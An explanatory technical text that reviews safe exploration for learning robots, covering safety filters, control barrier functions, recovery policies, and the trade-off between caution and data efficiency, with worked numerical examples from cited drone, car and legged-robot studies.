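A cautious robot needs some way of acting that is already known to be fairly safe. For small cars, driving slowly is usually safe enough. RACER assumes that part of the range of possible actions is safe from the start, which Stachowicz and Levine list as a limitation. They note that doing nothing is often safe, but not in every setting.

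In some situations, a robot that slows down whenever it is unsure could cause the failure it is trying to avoid. A car that stops on a railroad crossing is in more danger than one that keeps going, a fixed-wing airplane has to keep moving to stay in the air, and a car that crosses mud too slowly may sink.

Like Yang and colleagues, Vignola and colleagues hold that safe exploration requires some prior knowledge. Before their race car began to learn by itself, they gave it 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but suboptimal policy, or about seven minutes of driving at the car's 60 steps per second. Their mathematical guarantee assumes a simpler kind of model and doesn't cover the neural networks on the real car.

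In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) keep a cautious initial policy available throughout training. They used the same kind of race car, with three tires in its way, and trained the cautious policy in a simulator. At each step, the software adds the collision cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the car takes the proposed action and the cautious policy then finishes the run. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over.

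The estimate is pessimistic because it adds a penalty when the networks that predict the car's motion disagree. Suppose the budget is 15, the cost so far is 4 and the predicted future cost is 6. In a familiar situation, disagreement might add 2, for a total of 12, and the new policy keeps driving. In an unfamiliar one it might add 6, and the total of 16 exceeds the budget, so the cautious policy takes over. As the networks learn, the penalty shrinks and the new policy can drive more of the route.

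Over five training runs on the real car, the average collision cost stayed within the budget, and the reward was roughly double the cautious policy's. The setup was favorable because a motion-capture system tracked the car's position and the tires stayed in place.

The quality of the fallback affects learning as well as safety. In a simulated navigation task, Wendl and colleagues compared a trained cautious policy with a simple rule that braked the robot whenever the software predicted trouble. Both kept the robot within its safety budget, but the robot learned more slowly with the braking rule. Braking stops the robot's progress toward its goal, while a cautious policy keeps it moving and gives the learning algorithm an example of how to get there.

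## Safety filters and takeover controllers

One kind of safety filter is a cautious policy that takes over before the collision budget runs out. The simplest kind requires only an estimate of how hard the robot can brake and involves no learning.

### Braking before the wall

A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v travels v²/2a before it stops. If there is a wall at distance d, the car can still stop in time as long as

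v ≤ √(2ad)

With 2 meters to the wall and braking of 4 meters per second squared, the speed limit is 4 meters per second. It falls to 2.8 meters per second at 1 meter from the wall and 2 at half a meter. The filter leaves the learning policy's commands unchanged until the robot reaches the limit, then overrides them and brakes fully.

This filter acts while the car can still avoid a collision, whereas a scripted back-up routine frees the car after one. The filter works only if its values for braking, distance and delay are accurate. If a slippery floor halves the braking, a car that starts to brake at 4 meters per second with 2 meters left will hit the wall at 2.8 meters per second, with half of its original kinetic energy. With normal grip, if the sensor reads 2 meters when the wall is 1.5 meters away, the car will hit it at 2 meters per second. A braking delay of 0.2 seconds reduces the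 safe speed at 2 meters from 4 to about 3.3 meters per second.

### Control barrier functions

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain how to extend this idea to other robots and hazards. The designer writes a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For the car, h can be the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, d − v²/2a. This h is a control barrier function if the robot always has at least one available action for which

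dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. A robot that starts in a safe state and always takes such actions stays in the safe states.

The condition lets the safety margin shrink quickly when it is large and not at all when it reaches zero. If α(h) = 2h, the car 2 meters from the wall has these limits:

| Speed | Margin h | Highest allowed acceleration |
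| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 m/s | 1.5 m | 2 m/s² |
| 3 m/s | 0.9 m | −1.7 m/s² (moderate braking) |
| 4 m/s | 0 m | −4 m/s² (full braking) |

Some older methods required that h never decrease. Under that rule, this car would have to brake fully whenever it moved toward the wall, even from 50 meters away.

The filter chooses the allowed action closest to the one the policy proposed. For example, if the robot were moving at 3 m/s, the filter would leave proposed braking of 3 m/s² unchanged but would increase proposed braking of 1 m/s² to 1.7 m/s².

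The guarantee assumes that the designers know how the robot's state responds to its actions, that the controller knows the current state, and that it can adjust the action continuously. Real robots have noisy sensors and act after a delay. Ames and colleagues note that noise and modeling errors can push a robot out of the safe set, and that the same condition then drives it back. This helps if the designers left some space between the edge of the safe set and the wall, but not if the edge is the last point at which the car could have stopped. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extended the theory to robots whose motion differs somewhat from the model.

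### A drone that learned under a filter

Finding a suitable h is hard for a complicated robot. Reachability analysis computes one from a model of the robot by treating safety as a game between the controller and a disturbance, such as wind. For each state, it calculates the smallest safety margin the robot will ever have if the controller acts optimally and the disturbance is as harmful as possible. The learning policy may take any action while this value is positive, but the filter imposes the safest action once it falls to zero.

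The size of the disturbance strongly affects how fast the filter lets a drone fall. Suppose full thrust decelerates a falling drone at 5 meters per second squared, but a disturbance could reduce this by 1.5. At 1 meter above the floor, the filter would then allow a falling speed of 2.6 meters per second instead of 3.2.

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, used such a filter on a real quadrotor while it learned to fly up and down between heights of 1.5 and 0.1 meters. They set all the policy's parameters to zero, so its first action was to let the drone fall. The filter applied full thrust and stopped the fall just above the floor. This happened repeatedly until, after about 40 seconds, the policy got the drone to climb toward the target height. After a minute the drone was roughly following its course,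 and it never crashed.

The filter slowed learning at first. The policy was trained with an on-policy algorithm, and data recorded while the filter was in control contained little information about what the policy's own commands would have done.

In a second experiment, the software refined its model during flight. The initial model included disturbances of up to 1.5 meters per second squared everywhere. After ten seconds, the software estimated a narrower range from the flight data, but this estimate was too optimistic. The software detected that the measured disturbances were close to the edge of the predicted range, so it kept the drone away from the floor. With 20 seconds of data, it computed a better estimate, which let the drone fly in a larger region than the initial model had allowed.

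The third experiment tested the drone with and without this check. About 45 seconds into the flight, the researchers switched on a fan near the floor. The model did not include the fan. The drone stayed out of the disturbed air when it used the check, but hit the ground several times without it, even though the filter was still running.

The task was much simpler than flying through a building. The model had only two variables, height and vertical speed, while a separate controller kept the drone level and a motion-capture system tracked it. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the computation scales poorly as variables are added. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 points for two variables but a trillion for six.

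### Recovery RL

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, replace the model with a learned estimate of risk. One neural network, the safety critic, estimates how likely the robot is to break a constraint if it takes a proposed action, with later violations counting for less. It learns toward the target

c + (1 − c) × γ × Q(next state, next action)

where c is 1 if the robot is already breaking the constraint and 0 otherwise, γ is the discount, and Q is the critic's own estimate for the next step. If the estimate for the proposed action exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy acts instead. It has learned to choose actions that reduce the estimated risk.

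With a discount of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3, for example, the recovery policy would take over five steps before a certain crash, or two steps before a crash with a 50 percent chance. "Recovery" here refers to action before a collision, unlike the back-up routines on wheeled robots. In these experiments, a violation ended the attempt.

The critic needs examples of danger to learn from, so the researchers first gave it recordings of deliberate violations. For the navigation tasks, a simple program started the robot in various places and steered it toward the nearest obstacle. This moves some collisions to an earlier stage, where people can supervise them, but doesn't eliminate them. In one simulated task, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good results.

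The physical test used a surgical robot arm, which had to move its tip to within 2 millimeters of a target without touching obstacles. An overhead camera provided the software's only view of the scene. Thananjeyan and colleagues report about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method. They ran each method only three times, and they did not count the violations in the earlier recordings. The test is also weak evidence of how the method would work on a fast car, because an arm can usually stop almost at once.

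In most of the simulated tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The critic had therefore detected the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't get the robot out of it. The researchers suggest that the critic's warning could trigger a call to a human supervisor instead.

### Which action to record

Overruling the policy creates a problem for learning, because the robot's next state results from an action the policy didn't choose. Suppose a car's policy requests 3 meters per second toward a wall, and the filter reduces this to 1. The car stays safe, but its designers have to choose which speed to store with the resulting state.

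If the learning algorithm stores the requested speed, the policy learns that requesting 3 meters per second near a wall is harmless. This is true while the safety filter is on, but it becomes dangerous when someone switches the filter off, as in the simulated drone tests by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues. If the algorithm stores the executed speed, the data describe the car's motion correctly, but the policy may never learn the effects of its requests and so may keep making them.

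An on-policy algorithm has to store the action the policy proposed, while an off-policy one can use either that or the action the robot carried out. Recovery RL stores both, in separate datasets. The task policy learns from its proposed actions, and the safety critic learns from the executed ones. When Thananjeyan and colleagues trained the task policy on the executed actions instead, it rarely completed its task.

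A policy that doesn't account for its filter can also cause chattering, where the robot jerks back and forth as the policy repeatedly pushes toward a limit and the filter pushes back. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reduced chattering by training policies with the filter on and penalizing each correction. They did all the training in simulation, then flew the policies on a real Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor, with the filter on. The best policy trained with the filter and correction penalty scored 316 out of a possible 375, compared with 264 for one trained without a filter or any penalty. But a policy trained with no filter and a penalty for breaking limits scored 312, so most of the improvement didn't require filtering during training.

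In the real flights, the filter's mathematical guarantee didn't cover the largest model errors the researchers had measured. The filter needs an upper bound on the difference between the model's predictions and the drone's real motion. The largest measured difference was 0.127, but the researchers used a bound of 0.052 because there were many outliers.

### SafeExplorer's falls

Daneshmand and colleagues address the recording problem for on-policy learning. In SafeExplorer, a fixed recovery controller takes over whenever a simulated legged robot leaves a region around its normal upright posture. This region grows during training, so the policy gradually gets more freedom.

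A common correction for data from another controller compares how likely each controller was to choose the recorded action. This doesn't work if the recovery controller is deterministic, because it then has no spread of probabilities to compare. SafeExplorer instead updates the policy only from steps on which the policy itself acted. Events during a takeover still affect the estimated value of the actions that led to it. A separate term trains the policy to copy the recovery controller's actions, but only from successful takeovers.

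The table gives average falls over ten training runs. The last column also counts the falls that occurred while the recovery controller itself was learning:

| Simulated robot | Falls with standard PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction with recovery training included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-legged runner | 3,899 | 15 | 21.3 times |
| Four-legged "Ant" | 37,600 | 866 | 2.0 times |
| Model of the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot | 17,458 | 830 | 2.8 times |

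The reductions in the last column imply totals of roughly 180, 19,000 and 6,200 falls. SafeExplorer prevents most falls if a good recovery controller already exists, but developing one by trial and error can cause thousands. Reusing the controller for several training runs would spread those falls across them. The researchers present the method as a better learning rule for simulation and fine-tuning, and say they don't claim that it makes training from scratch practical on hardware.

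The quality of the recovery controller matters as much as the learning rule. The controller succeeded in only 70 to 91 percent of takeovers on the Ant, compared with at least 97 percent on the other two robots. The Ant fell about 52,000 times with an adapted version of Recovery RL, more than with PPO and no recovery controller, though the same method cut falls by 90 percent on the Go1. The adaptation used Recovery RL's data rule with an on-policy algorithm, whereas the original tests used an off-policy one. On another simulated robot, poor recovery controllers led to about three times as many falls as PPO alone. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the controller's success rate before training starts.

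### A real ground vehicle under a filter

The group that trained a vehicle on campus roads with a person ready to take over has since replaced the person with a filter. In *Beyond Safe Execution*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an uncrewed ground vehicle to drive around obstacles. Its policy proposes a nearby point to drive to instead of controlling the steering directly, and a predictive controller uses a simple model to simulate the vehicle's path to that point.

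The filter accepts the proposal only if the barrier value h meets the condition

h(next step) ≥ ρ × h(this step)

at every step of the simulated path, where ρ is at least 0 and less than 1. If ρ is 0.8, a margin of 1 meter may shrink to 80 centimeters at the next step and 64 at the one after. The path must also end in a state from which a backup controller can keep the vehicle safe. If a proposal fails these checks, the filter looks for another point that passes, such as one that takes the vehicle around the obstacle.

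The software stores both the proposed and the corrected point. It trains the value estimates on the corrected point, because that point produced the recorded result, and trains the policy to propose points that won't need correcting. Another network predicts how often the filter will intervene later, which encourages the policy to slow down or change course early. The corrections influence learning less as the policy needs fewer of them.

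A person first drove 24 demonstration runs past a pair of obstacles, with half the runs on each side. The vehicle then practiced on two other courses. One blocked a route from the demonstrations, and the other required a figure eight around two obstacles. A third course, a right-angle bend with two obstacles, was used only for testing. Li and colleagues tested each method 20 times per course. They switched the filter off for the learned policies but kept the predictive controller that steered toward each point.

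| Method | Blocked route | Figure eight | Unseen bend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictive controller with the barrier condition, no learning | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Imitation of the human driver | 85% | 65% | 55% |
| Standard reinforcement learning, trained under the filter | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Full method | 100% | 100% | 95% |

On the blocked route, the filter corrected 0.7 percent of the full method's proposals and 4.3 percent of the imitation policy's. The full method clearly improved on its starting point, but it beat standard reinforcement learning by only one or two trials per course, a difference that could be due to chance.

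The first row matters most for safety. The fixed controller, which obeys the same kind of barrier condition, failed three times on the unseen bend. Li and colleagues show it touching the second obstacle in one of these runs. A controller with a correct barrier condition can still collide if its predictions are wrong or if it commits to a path that leaves too little room later.

Their theorem shows how prediction errors add up. If the real margin can be up to ε smaller at each step than the condition allows, it can eventually fall to −ε/(1 − ρ). With ρ at 0.8 and errors of up to 5 centimeters per step, the vehicle could end up 25 centimeters past the boundary, so the designers would have to place the boundary at least that far from the obstacle. The theorem assumes that the filter can always find an acceptable point, and it covers only the moments when the filter checks the vehicle.

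The paper gives no collision count for the real vehicle's training. In simulation, the average safety cost of a training run was 0.18 with the full method and 18.2 with a version that learned only from task rewards. Both used the same filter, so safety also depended on how strongly the policy tended toward unsafe actions.

### Do filters make robots slow?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect safety filter does not limit how well a robot can ultimately perform, although many researchers believe that filters do. A perfect filter changes an action only if that action could take the robot to a state from which it can't be sure of avoiding failure. Every policy that never fails is therefore still available, including the fastest one. The policy needs no information about the filter, as long as the filter stays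 on after training. In simulated tests, filtered robots broke no constraints during training and performed at least as well as unfiltered ones.

The theorem compares the filtered robot with the best policy that never fails. A racing driver who accepts a small risk of crashing may be faster than any such policy, but the filter would prevent that kind of driving. RACER therefore uses soft limits, which discourage risky actions without forbidding them. The theorem also covers only performance at the end of training, not how long training takes. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that training the policy to account for its filter, by penalizing corrections, improved its scores.

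A bigger difficulty is that a real filter's estimate of braking can be wrong. If the filter assumes the car can brake at 3 meters per second squared when it can manage 4, it limits the car to 3.5 meters per second at 2 meters from a wall instead of 4, which is safe but unnecessarily slow. If the filter assumes 4 and the floor allows only 3, a car traveling at the filter's limit hits the wall at 2 meters per second. On rough ground, where grip changes from one meter to the next, a filter that has to keep the car safe everywhere must assume the worst grip, so the car will be slow almost everywhere.

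Defenders of filters reply that the robot can refine the model from its own data, as the drone did when it estimated the disturbance. The safety limits on Vignola and colleagues' race car similarly became less strict as its networks learned how the car moved. To account for delays in the motion-capture system and the car's controls, the researchers gave the networks the five most recent measurements instead of one. Refining the model this way works well for quantities such as braking strength, which a car can measure safely by braking early in an open space.

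Safety filters are harder to design for robots that rely on camera images. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that engineers often can't write exact rules for how an image will change or which images show danger. Their learned critic doesn't need such rules, but it gives no guarantee of safety. By contrast, the filters on the real drones and the race car relied on motion capture, and the policy on the ground vehicle received measured distances to obstacles.

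If a safety filter wrongly keeps a robot out of an area, the robot can't collect the data that would correct the mistake. For example, if the filter classifies tall grass as a wall, the robot never learns that it can get through. An overcautious human monitor causes the same problem.

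## Safety against data efficiency

Safety filters, careful monitors and cautious planners all reduce the number of failures per hour, but they can also reduce how much the robot learns per hour. The total for a training run depends on both:

total failures = failure rate × practice time

Suppose a robot fails 10 times an hour and needs 4 hours to learn its task, for a total of 40 failures. A more cautious version fails 5 times an hour but needs 12 hours, for a total of 60. Because the cautious version fails half as often, it has fewer failures overall only if it needs less than twice as much practice.

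Driving slowly can lower a robot's hourly collision rate even if the robot is no better at avoiding obstacles. At half the speed, it passes half as many obstacles in an hour, so it hits half as many. If it has to cover the same distance to learn the task, it takes twice as long and has just as many collisions.

Those collisions are milder, however. If the cautious robot in the example drives at half the speed, each of its crashes has a quarter of the kinetic energy, so its 60 crashes have as much energy in total as 15 of the faster robot's. Its 60 crashes are still worse than the faster robot's 40 for someone who has to walk over and reset the robot each time, but they may be much better for someone who pays for broken parts.

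Failures after training also matter. If the finished robot works for 1,000 hours, a policy that fails once every 10 hours will fail 100 times, and one that fails once every 20 hours will fail 50 times. Avoiding those 50 failures outweighs 20 extra failures during training, provided that the training failures are no more serious.

### Does caution slow learning?

A robot learns by comparing the outcomes of its actions, and caution narrows the range of those outcomes. A slow robot covers less ground per hour, and one that rarely fails has few mistakes to learn from. In the 2017 study by Kahn and colleagues, the cautious real drone had fewer collisions but took longer to approach its target speed and performed worse at the end.

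On the other hand, crashes take up time that the robot could spend practicing. How much time depends on how quickly it can start again. The table shows the share of a training session that a robot spends driving:

| Time lost per crash | A crash after every 3 seconds of driving | A crash after every 6 seconds of driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 seconds (reset by hand) | 13% | 23% |
| 2 seconds (automatic recovery) | 60% | 75% |

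Suppose the robot that crashes half as often needs twice as much driving to learn the task. If a person resets it by hand, its total training session is only 13 percent longer, because it loses less time to crashes per minute of driving. With automatic recovery, the session is 60 percent longer. A good recovery routine therefore weakens one of the main arguments for caution, because each crash takes up so little time.

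Crashes may also distort what the robot learns. RACER's simulated cars rolled over far less often than those trained with a standard algorithm and still finished faster. Stachowicz and Levine tentatively attribute this to the critics having fewer extreme events to fit. Repeated crashes can crowd out other data. In simulation, allowing two collisions per episode sped up learning, but allowing 50 made the policy worse.

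These results are compatible if the value of each additional crash falls quickly. A robot's first collision with a glass door gives it new information, but the fiftieth adds very little and may do just as much damage. Caution therefore loses much less useful data when it prevents repeat collisions than when it prevents first ones.

A robot usually loses less information by slowing down in risky areas than by avoiding them. Fast driving is an exception, because a car can't fully learn how its tires slide at 6 meters per second by driving at 2.

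The drone study and the RACER experiments both compared versions after similar amounts of practice, and neither measured how many times a robot fails before reaching a given level of skill. Caution clearly helped RACER's simulated cars, but the cautious drone might have needed many more flights to catch up, with more collisions along the way. A direct test would train every version to the same standard and count the failures.

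### A safeguard that allows bolder exploration

Some safeguards let a robot explore more aggressively. *120 Minutes and a Laptop* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that learns to drive to the place shown in a photograph. It first explores with random commands, while a LIDAR stops its forward motion whenever an obstacle is too close. The policy steers from camera images alone.

Liu and colleagues designed the random commands to cover as much ground as possible in a limited time. When each command is independent of the last, the robot tends to get trapped near the edges of the area, as it did in their simulated maze. They used pink noise instead, a random signal in which nearby values tend to be similar. Ordinary pink noise seldom produces extreme values, so the robot would rarely drive at full speed. The software therefore converts each value x into a command

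a = a_min + (a_max − a_min) × Φ(x/σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ gives the fraction of a bell curve that lies below a value. This makes every part of the command range equally likely. About a quarter of the forward commands then call for more than three-quarters of the top speed, which would be reckless in a cluttered room without the LIDAR stop.

Collecting the data, training the policy on a laptop and deploying it took less than two hours in total, without human intervention. The software excluded close-up views of walls and other featureless surfaces from the practice goals because including them made the policy worse. At least for this task, images taken up against obstacles were among the least useful.

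The LIDAR stop stayed on during the real tests, so they don't show how safely the camera policy would drive by itself.

### Starting with other robots' experience

A robot that starts with useful data can do less of its own risky practice. One slow lap driven by a human prevented many of FastRLAP's collisions, and BADGR adapted to a new area with only three more hours of driving because it kept its older recordings.

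In *Lifelong Autonomous Improvement of Navigation Foundation Models in the Wild*, Stachowicz, Ignatova and Levine (2025) extend this idea to LiReN, a general navigation model they first presented in 2024. They trained it on recordings from several kinds of robots, then let it improve through its own driving where it was deployed.

The initial training uses offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recordings without any new driving. The difficulty is that the network may greatly overestimate an action that no robot in the recordings ever tried, and no new experience corrects the mistake. LiReN uses conservative Q-learning, which reduces this problem by adding a penalty to the training error. In its usual form, the penalty is a constant α multiplied by

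log Σ exp Q(each possible action) − Q(recorded action)

where Q is the estimated value of an action. Suppose there are only two actions. If the recorded one has a value of 5 and the untried one has a value of 8, the expression equals 3.05. If training lowers the untried action's value to 4, the expression falls to 0.31. The network therefore learns to prefer actions that the recordings support.

The commands in the project's code, which the GitHub user kylestach published under the same title as the paper, set α to 1 for the initial training and 0.3 for learning on the robot. The lower setting makes sense because a robot can try an overrated action while driving and correct its estimate. If the action is dangerous, however, the robot may have to collide with something before it corrects the estimate.

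Under the same instructions, before the robot can practice, people have to drive it around with a joystick to map the building, mark zones it must keep out of, and record a loop of places for it to visit. The robot then chooses its own goals along the loop and returns to its charging dock when the battery falls below 20 percent. If ten attempts in a row end in a crash or a forbidden zone, it sends a message asking for help and waits.

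A system that follows this rule can crash often and still go a long time without asking for help. If each attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of ending in a crash, the robot would make about 2,000 attempts on average before crashing ten times in a row. The rule is good at finding a trapped robot, but the number of messages is a poor measure of how safely the robot drives.

According to UC Berkeley's *LiReN* project page, the robot occasionally hit low-contrast obstacles before it practiced in its new surroundings and drove without collisions afterward. The page doesn't give the number of collisions or the hours of practice. *SELFI* (Hirose, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports that a robot learned to avoid small and transparent objects quickly and with fewer human interventions.

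Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *AllDayNav*, give more detailed success rates for a four-legged robot, which is a useful comparison for wheeled ones. They first trained its policy on 50,000 simulated trips. In each new building, the robot then collected images, used a language model to invent instructions such as "Go to the red sofa", and practiced following them. A LIDAR helped it avoid obstacles. The researchers tested it on 100 instructions that it hadn't practiced:

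| Place | Success before practice | Success after practice | Steps per attempt, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory | 58% | 96% | 180 → 97 |
| Living room | 60% | 97% | 212 → 90 |
| Home | 49% | 87% | 232 → 118 |

With the simulated trips alone, the robot succeeded in about half of its attempts in the real building, and practice there removed most of the remaining failures. But the paper's main text doesn't report the hours of real practice, the number of collisions or how often people helped, so it's unclear from these results whether the improvement was efficient or safe.

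The reward did little to discourage collisions. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, while each collision subtracted 0.1, the same as ten extra steps. Ignoring the discount for delay, 100 collisions would cancel the reward for reaching the goal once. The robot's safety presumably depended much more on the LIDAR than on what it learned. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explicitly constrain exploration for settings where safety is critical.

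Earlier experience also becomes less useful when the surroundings change. In a simulated test, a sudden change of scene cut the robot's success rate from 98.9 to 68.5 percent, and more practice raised it to 96.4 percent. A robot that keeps learning on the job is therefore likely to fail more often for a while after each major change.

### Real driving among virtual pedestrians

Researchers can also train a real robot around simulated hazards. In *Incremental Residual Reinforcement Learning Toward Real-World Learning for Social Navigation* (2026), Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues trained a wheeled robot to cross an open space without hitting pedestrians. During training, software simulated people walking through the same space. The robot's movements, delays and positioning errors were real, but a collision with a simulated person couldn't hurt anyone.

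The robot already had a simple method for avoiding people, which treats the goal as an attractive force and each pedestrian as a repulsive one. The learned policy only adds a correction:

executed action = basic action + learned correction

If the basic method sets a forward speed of 0.6 meters per second and the correction is −0.5, the robot moves at 0.1 meters per second and lets the person pass. Because the robot starts with a reasonable way of driving, it doesn't have to learn everything by trial and error.

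The learning algorithm uses each step once and then discards it so that it can run on the robot's own computer. This makes it less data-efficient than off-policy methods, which reuse old recordings. In a separate simulated test, the robot collided in 1.2 percent of episodes with this algorithm, 0.1 percent with a version of soft actor-critic that kept its data, and 19.4 percent with the basic method alone.

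For the real experiment, Nagahisa and colleagues first trained the policy in simulation with two pedestrians who made room for the robot. They then gave the real robot 100 episodes of practice with two virtual pedestrians who ignored it. At about 7 seconds per episode, this was roughly 12 minutes of driving. They tested the robot before and after with both virtual and real people:

| Test | Success before | Success after | Collisions before | Collisions after |
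| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virtual pedestrians, 50 trials | 52% | 82% | 44% | 18% |
| Real pedestrians, 30 trials | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

The improvement with virtual pedestrians is too large to be due to chance. With real people, trials that ended in a collision fell from 18 to 12, which could be chance. The robot learned to wait for people instead of cutting in front of them, which makes sense when pedestrians aren't watching where they are going.

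A collision rate of 40 percent is still far too high for a robot that works near people. The tests were riskier for people than the training was, because 30 of the 60 trials with real pedestrians ended in a recorded collision. Virtual hazards can make training safer, but researchers eventually have to test the robot around real ones.

Part of the gap between the two tests may come from perception. The positions of virtual pedestrians come from the software that generates them, but the robot has to detect real pedestrians with its LIDAR. The detector often misclassified fixed objects as people, so the researchers had to add a filter. Real pedestrians may also move in ways the virtual ones don't.

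This approach works best when contact would add little information. The robot can learn to stay away from people without hitting them. But virtual tall grass would be of little use to BADGR, because someone would have to specify in advance which patches the robot could push through.

### Training entirely in simulation

Training can also take place without the real vehicle. In *TADPO*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a policy only in a simulator, then used it to drive a 2-ton off-road vehicle without adjusting it on real data. For this vehicle, they write, "any collision would result in significant damage".

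Unlimited crashes in the simulator did not make the task easy to learn. Neither PPO nor soft actor-critic completed a single test route. Their random actions rarely led to progress over such long distances, so they gathered too little useful experience. PPO also settled into overly cautious driving.

Wu and colleagues therefore trained a teacher policy first. A planner that was too slow for real-time driving gave it closely spaced points to follow. The final policy, called the student, received only widely spaced points and learned partly from recordings of the teacher and partly from its own practice. For each recorded action, the software calculates

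Δ = teacher's actual return − student's expected return

and lets the student learn from the action only if Δ is positive. If the teacher earned 8 and the student expected to earn 5 from the same situation, the action is worth copying. If the student expected 9, the software ignores the recording. The student also stops copying an action once it is about 1.5 times as likely as the teacher to choose it. With this guidance, it completed 67 to 85 percent of the simulated test routes, depending on the terrain.

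The real vehicle completed an 800-meter course at an average of 3.4 meters per second. On a shorter course with randomly placed traffic barrels, it covered an average of 71 percent of the distance over 12 runs. The paper doesn't report how many runs the vehicle finished or how many ended in a collision. The average on obstacle courses in the simulator was 96 percent. The drop doesn't measure the simulator's errors alone, because the real vehicle had different sensors and steering and drove on different terrain.

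At 3.4 meters per second, the vehicle has over 10,000 joules of kinetic energy, so learning the same skills through real crashes was unrealistic. Simulation allowed Wu and colleagues to put a learned policy on a vehicle this size, although the policy's results with the barrels show that it still needed improvement.

### Practicing in a model learned from real driving

A simulator built from real recordings might reproduce the vehicle's behavior more closely. In *Verti-WM*, Pan, Xu and Xiao (2026) recorded 120 drives by a small four-wheeled robot on rough indoor terrain, about 70 minutes in total. They used the data to train a world model, a set of neural networks that predicts how the vehicle will move in response to each command. They then trained a policy inside this model, where rolling over can't damage the robot.

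The model combines two predictions. One comes from a network trained on hard ground, and the other from a network that includes equations for how wheels sink and slip in soft soil. A third network decides how to blend them:

movement = hard-ground prediction + w × (soft-soil prediction − hard-ground prediction)

If the predictions are 20 and 12 centimeters of forward movement and w is 0.5, the model moves the vehicle 16 centimeters. It then looks up the terrain at the new position on a map and repeats the process.

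Pan and colleagues first tested the approach with a model trained on data from a conventional simulator. The policy trained for 12 million steps in the model, equivalent to about 330 hours of driving, which took 1.4 hours of computing. Training in the original simulator took 33.5 hours. The two policies did about equally well, completing 19 and 18 of 20 test routes. The time saved doesn't account for the time needed to collect the data and train the model.

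On the real robot, the policy trained in a model learned from physical data completed four of five trials, compared with two of five for a policy transferred directly from simulation. It also tilted less in its successful runs, but took about 18 percent longer. With only five trials each, the difference in success could easily be chance. The paper is also inconsistent about how the direct-transfer policy was trained. One passage describes training it in a model learned from physical data, so it's unclear what the comparison isolates.

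The method also needs an accurate map of the terrain's height and surface type, which a robot exploring a new place wouldn't have. Its prediction errors build up over time. In simulated tests, the predicted position was off by 0.37 meters on hard ground and 0.64 meters on soft ground after only 1.6 seconds. A policy that practices for hundreds of hours in an imperfect model can learn to exploit its errors, for example by choosing a slope that the model wrongly predicts is safe.

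### How the balance changes with size

Crashes become more destructive as vehicles get larger, but their value as training data stays about the same. A full-size copy of a one-tenth-scale car is ten times as long, wide and tall, so it weighs roughly 1,000 times as much and hits a wall with roughly 1,000 times the energy at the same speed. The learning algorithm gets no more information from the larger car's crash, because the recording still shows one approach that ended in a collision.

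For a light, slow robot that recovers automatically, real practice is often better than simulation. A few hundred gentle bumps may cost less than building an accurate simulator, and the data comes from the real floor, sensors and motors. For a 2-ton vehicle, even a rough simulator can be very valuable if it prevents a few crashes.

But training in simulation doesn't prevent failures that the simulator models incorrectly. They appear when the vehicle starts work, and a policy that no longer learns will keep repeating them. If a vehicle will operate for thousands of hours, some careful real practice may reduce the total number of failures, even though it adds a few at first. Braking and grip at low speed are good subjects for this practice.

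Rollovers are harder because a model trained on safe driving has few examples from which to predict what happens near the tipping point, so researchers have to record some driving close to it. They can do this with a small robot, but it would be dangerous with a full-size vehicle. Equations like those in Verti-WM can help a model predict situations that its recordings don't cover, but they need accurate values for soil properties, which Pan and colleagues say are difficult to obtain across varied terrain.
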